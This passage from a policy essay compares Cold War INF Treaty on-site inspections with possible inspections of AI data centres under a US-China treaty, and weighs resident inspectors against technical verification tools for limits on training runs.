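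Hercules is a precedent for treating the two countries' sites as formally equal, but the United States opened a plant whose banned production line had already closed. The United States could similarly protect its leading AI developer by offering a data centre that runs only models already on sale. Chinese inspectors would learn little there, and China would probably offer a site that revealed equally little in return.

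A useful pair of sites would have to include current research. In this example, that means two buildings in each country, and another company might own the data centre. The developer could move a training run to rented chips elsewhere much faster than Hercules could have moved a rocket motor line. The treaty's rule for Votkinsk, which covered any plant that assembled a certain kind of missile, is therefore a better model than naming one site. Scher and colleagues similarly apply their rules to any large enough group of chips.

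Mutual access could be unequal even if the two sites were well matched. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States stopped alone, and they list losing this lead among the drawbacks of their plan. An American company would therefore probably have more to lose from mutual access. At Magna, by contrast, Soviet inspectors could hardly have closed a gap in rocket technology by measuring the outside of motors.

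### Getting the company to agree

Hercules most likely cooperated because it depended on defence orders. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI and may give less weight to national interests. A developer that earns most of its money from businesses and the public could give up a government contract more easily than Hercules could. Warrants like those in the 1998 chemical weapons law would not solve this problem, because they suit short visits better than daily reading of internal messages.

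A licensing law might work better. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that meat companies may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. These companies must accept inspectors to operate. AI developers would face a similar requirement under the MIRI draft, because they would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not adequately verify. This would give the US government much more leverage over the company than it had over Hercules. But the inspectors at power plants and slaughterhouses are American officials, so these examples are not a precedent for admitting foreign inspectors.

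An AI developer's consent to inspection would not cover its customers. Hercules could have turned away any truck whose owner objected to a check at the gate. An AI company may store private conversations and business documents from millions of people, so it would have to change its terms of service or keep this material from the inspectors.

The Chinese government would probably find it easier to make its company cooperate. That would help inspectors get in, but it would also make it easier for the government and the company to hide something together.

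### Who may come, and who goes with them

An AI treaty could copy the INF rule that let each government reject the other's inspectors without giving a reason, but the two governments might struggle to find inspectors both would accept. To recognise a disguised training run, an inspector needs to know how to train a large model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff worldwide. They also cite the head of an Amazon research lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model.

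China's best-qualified inspectors would therefore probably come from the American developer's competitors, and might return to them afterwards. The treaty could bar former inspectors from working for an AI developer for several years, but nothing would stop their government from questioning them about what they saw.

Escorts would be less effective at an AI company than at Magna, where the fence provided most of the protection. They could keep inspectors out of certain rooms and stop them from leaving with a drive, but not from remembering an idea. Nobody could memorise a model's weights, but a valuable training method may be short enough to explain in a phone call. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed for training about sevenfold. An unpublished idea with half that effect would be very valuable to a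 competitor.

Escorts would therefore have to control what appears on the inspectors' screens. That might work if inspectors needed only a few agreed records, but it is hard to combine with the access Choussat and Khoja propose. Inspectors who can read all the code and messages can also read the company's best ideas.

### Who pays, and what a delay would cost

At Magna, the US government paid for the portal road, and the Soviet Union paid for its inspectors' housing. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would fund the inspecting body. This funding arrangement would also keep inspectors from depending on the companies they check.

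Idle chips could cost more. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so the 100,000 chips in Texas would cost about $3.1 billion. If they last four years, each day of use costs about $2.1 million. A dispute that stopped the data centre for eight days, as long as the Soviet missile waited at Votkinsk in March 1990, would waste $17 million, compared with the $27,000 that the Votkinsk plant claimed.

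The company could reduce the loss by using the chips for permitted work while the dispute continued. It would still want to know in advance which government would compensate it for a false alarm. The public record of the Hercules arrangement contains no formula for such compensation.

### Disputes that last longer than the violation

The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission could take months to settle a question, which was tolerable because a few extra missiles would have mattered little. A company with a data centre could break an AI treaty much faster than that. Scher and colleagues assume that chips doing calculations with 8-bit numbers reach half their theoretical speed. At that rate, the Texas site would perform 10²² operations in about 100 seconds and 10²⁴ in less than three hours.

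Under the draft, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. In five days the site could finish more than 40 runs of 10²⁴ operations. The draft therefore relies on inspectors to approve large runs before they start.

This would give inspectors much more power than they had at Magna, where they could only report a suspicious truck. A Chinese inspector could hold up an American company's work, and the article on approval does not limit his reasons for doing so. Even an honest inspector might refuse approval out of caution, since the government that sent him would lose nothing from the delay. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors had to release a truck if they could see it was harmless. A similar rule could partly solve the problem by letting an AI company start a run unless the inspectors identified a specific breach.

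Unresolved disputes would go to an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The Council would act by consensus, so either country could block a ruling against itself, or even a challenge inspection on its own territory. The draft's last resort is much more dangerous than anything in the INF Treaty, because it allows countries to use sabotage or military force against a project that threatens to produce superintelligence.

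### When the inspectors would leave

Hercules knew from the start that the inspectors would leave by the middle of 2001. The MIRI draft has no end date, though it provides for a review every three years. A country can withdraw with 12 months' notice if it gives up or disables its large groups of chips.

A fixed end date would make the arrangement easier for a company to accept, but 13 years is too long to commit to one AI site. The chips would wear out or become obsolete several times over, and the company might move its important work elsewhere. The INF clause that ended monitoring after 12 months without assembly of a lookalike missile would suit a data centre better. Inspectors could leave a site that had done no large training runs for a year and return if the runs resumed, but someone would have to detect the new runs after the inspectors had left.

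### People or instruments

Choussat and Khoja favour human inspectors because governments could send them now. They accept that technical tools are not yet secure against a determined government, which might extract secret keys from a chip or use lasers to alter its calculations. Until better technology exists, Scher and colleagues would require chips to be either monitored continuously on site or switched off.

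Inspectors can also investigate things that a power meter cannot measure. For example, if a treaty banned AI systems from doing AI research on their own, inspectors could look up which jobs used the most computing and ask the staff what those jobs were for.

The obvious objection is that the inspectors would learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that inspections would change little because governments can already steal these secrets by hacking companies or bribing employees. They are too optimistic, because theft takes effort and may fail, and a company can respond by improving its security, whereas inspectors would have permanent, legal access. Anthropic's redactions also suggest that it still has secrets it considers worth protecting.

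Choussat and Khoja also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's military bases. But the INF Treaty kept inspectors out of missile factories, at American insistence. An AI developer's office is more like a factory than a base, because people design and build the product there.

Supporters of technical checks want to reveal much less. *Amodo's AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes tools that would prove a few narrow claims, for example that a group of chips is only running existing models, while keeping the weights, training data and customer data hidden. Amodo has a commercial interest because it builds such tools, but its approach protects trade secrets better than escorts could.

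The technology is at an early stage. Amodo is building a trial system on one rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing other methods on racks of H100 servers with a government-funded team. The team tries to defeat the methods and publishes both the failures and the successes. These trials use far fewer chips than a data centre with 100,000.

Inspectors would still have to install the instruments and check them for tampering. Companies may worry about having foreigners so close to sensitive work, but Baker notes that governments accepted this risk in nuclear inspections. He recommends starting with a limited system, since the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

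The better kind of inspection depends on what the AI treaty restricts. If it limits only the size of training runs, a small resident team could guard sealed instruments without reading any code, once the instruments are reliable. The developer could then keep its methods almost as private as Hercules kept its fuel recipes. If the treaty also bans certain kinds of research, inspectors will have to read code and messages, because no current instrument can distinguish banned research from permitted research.
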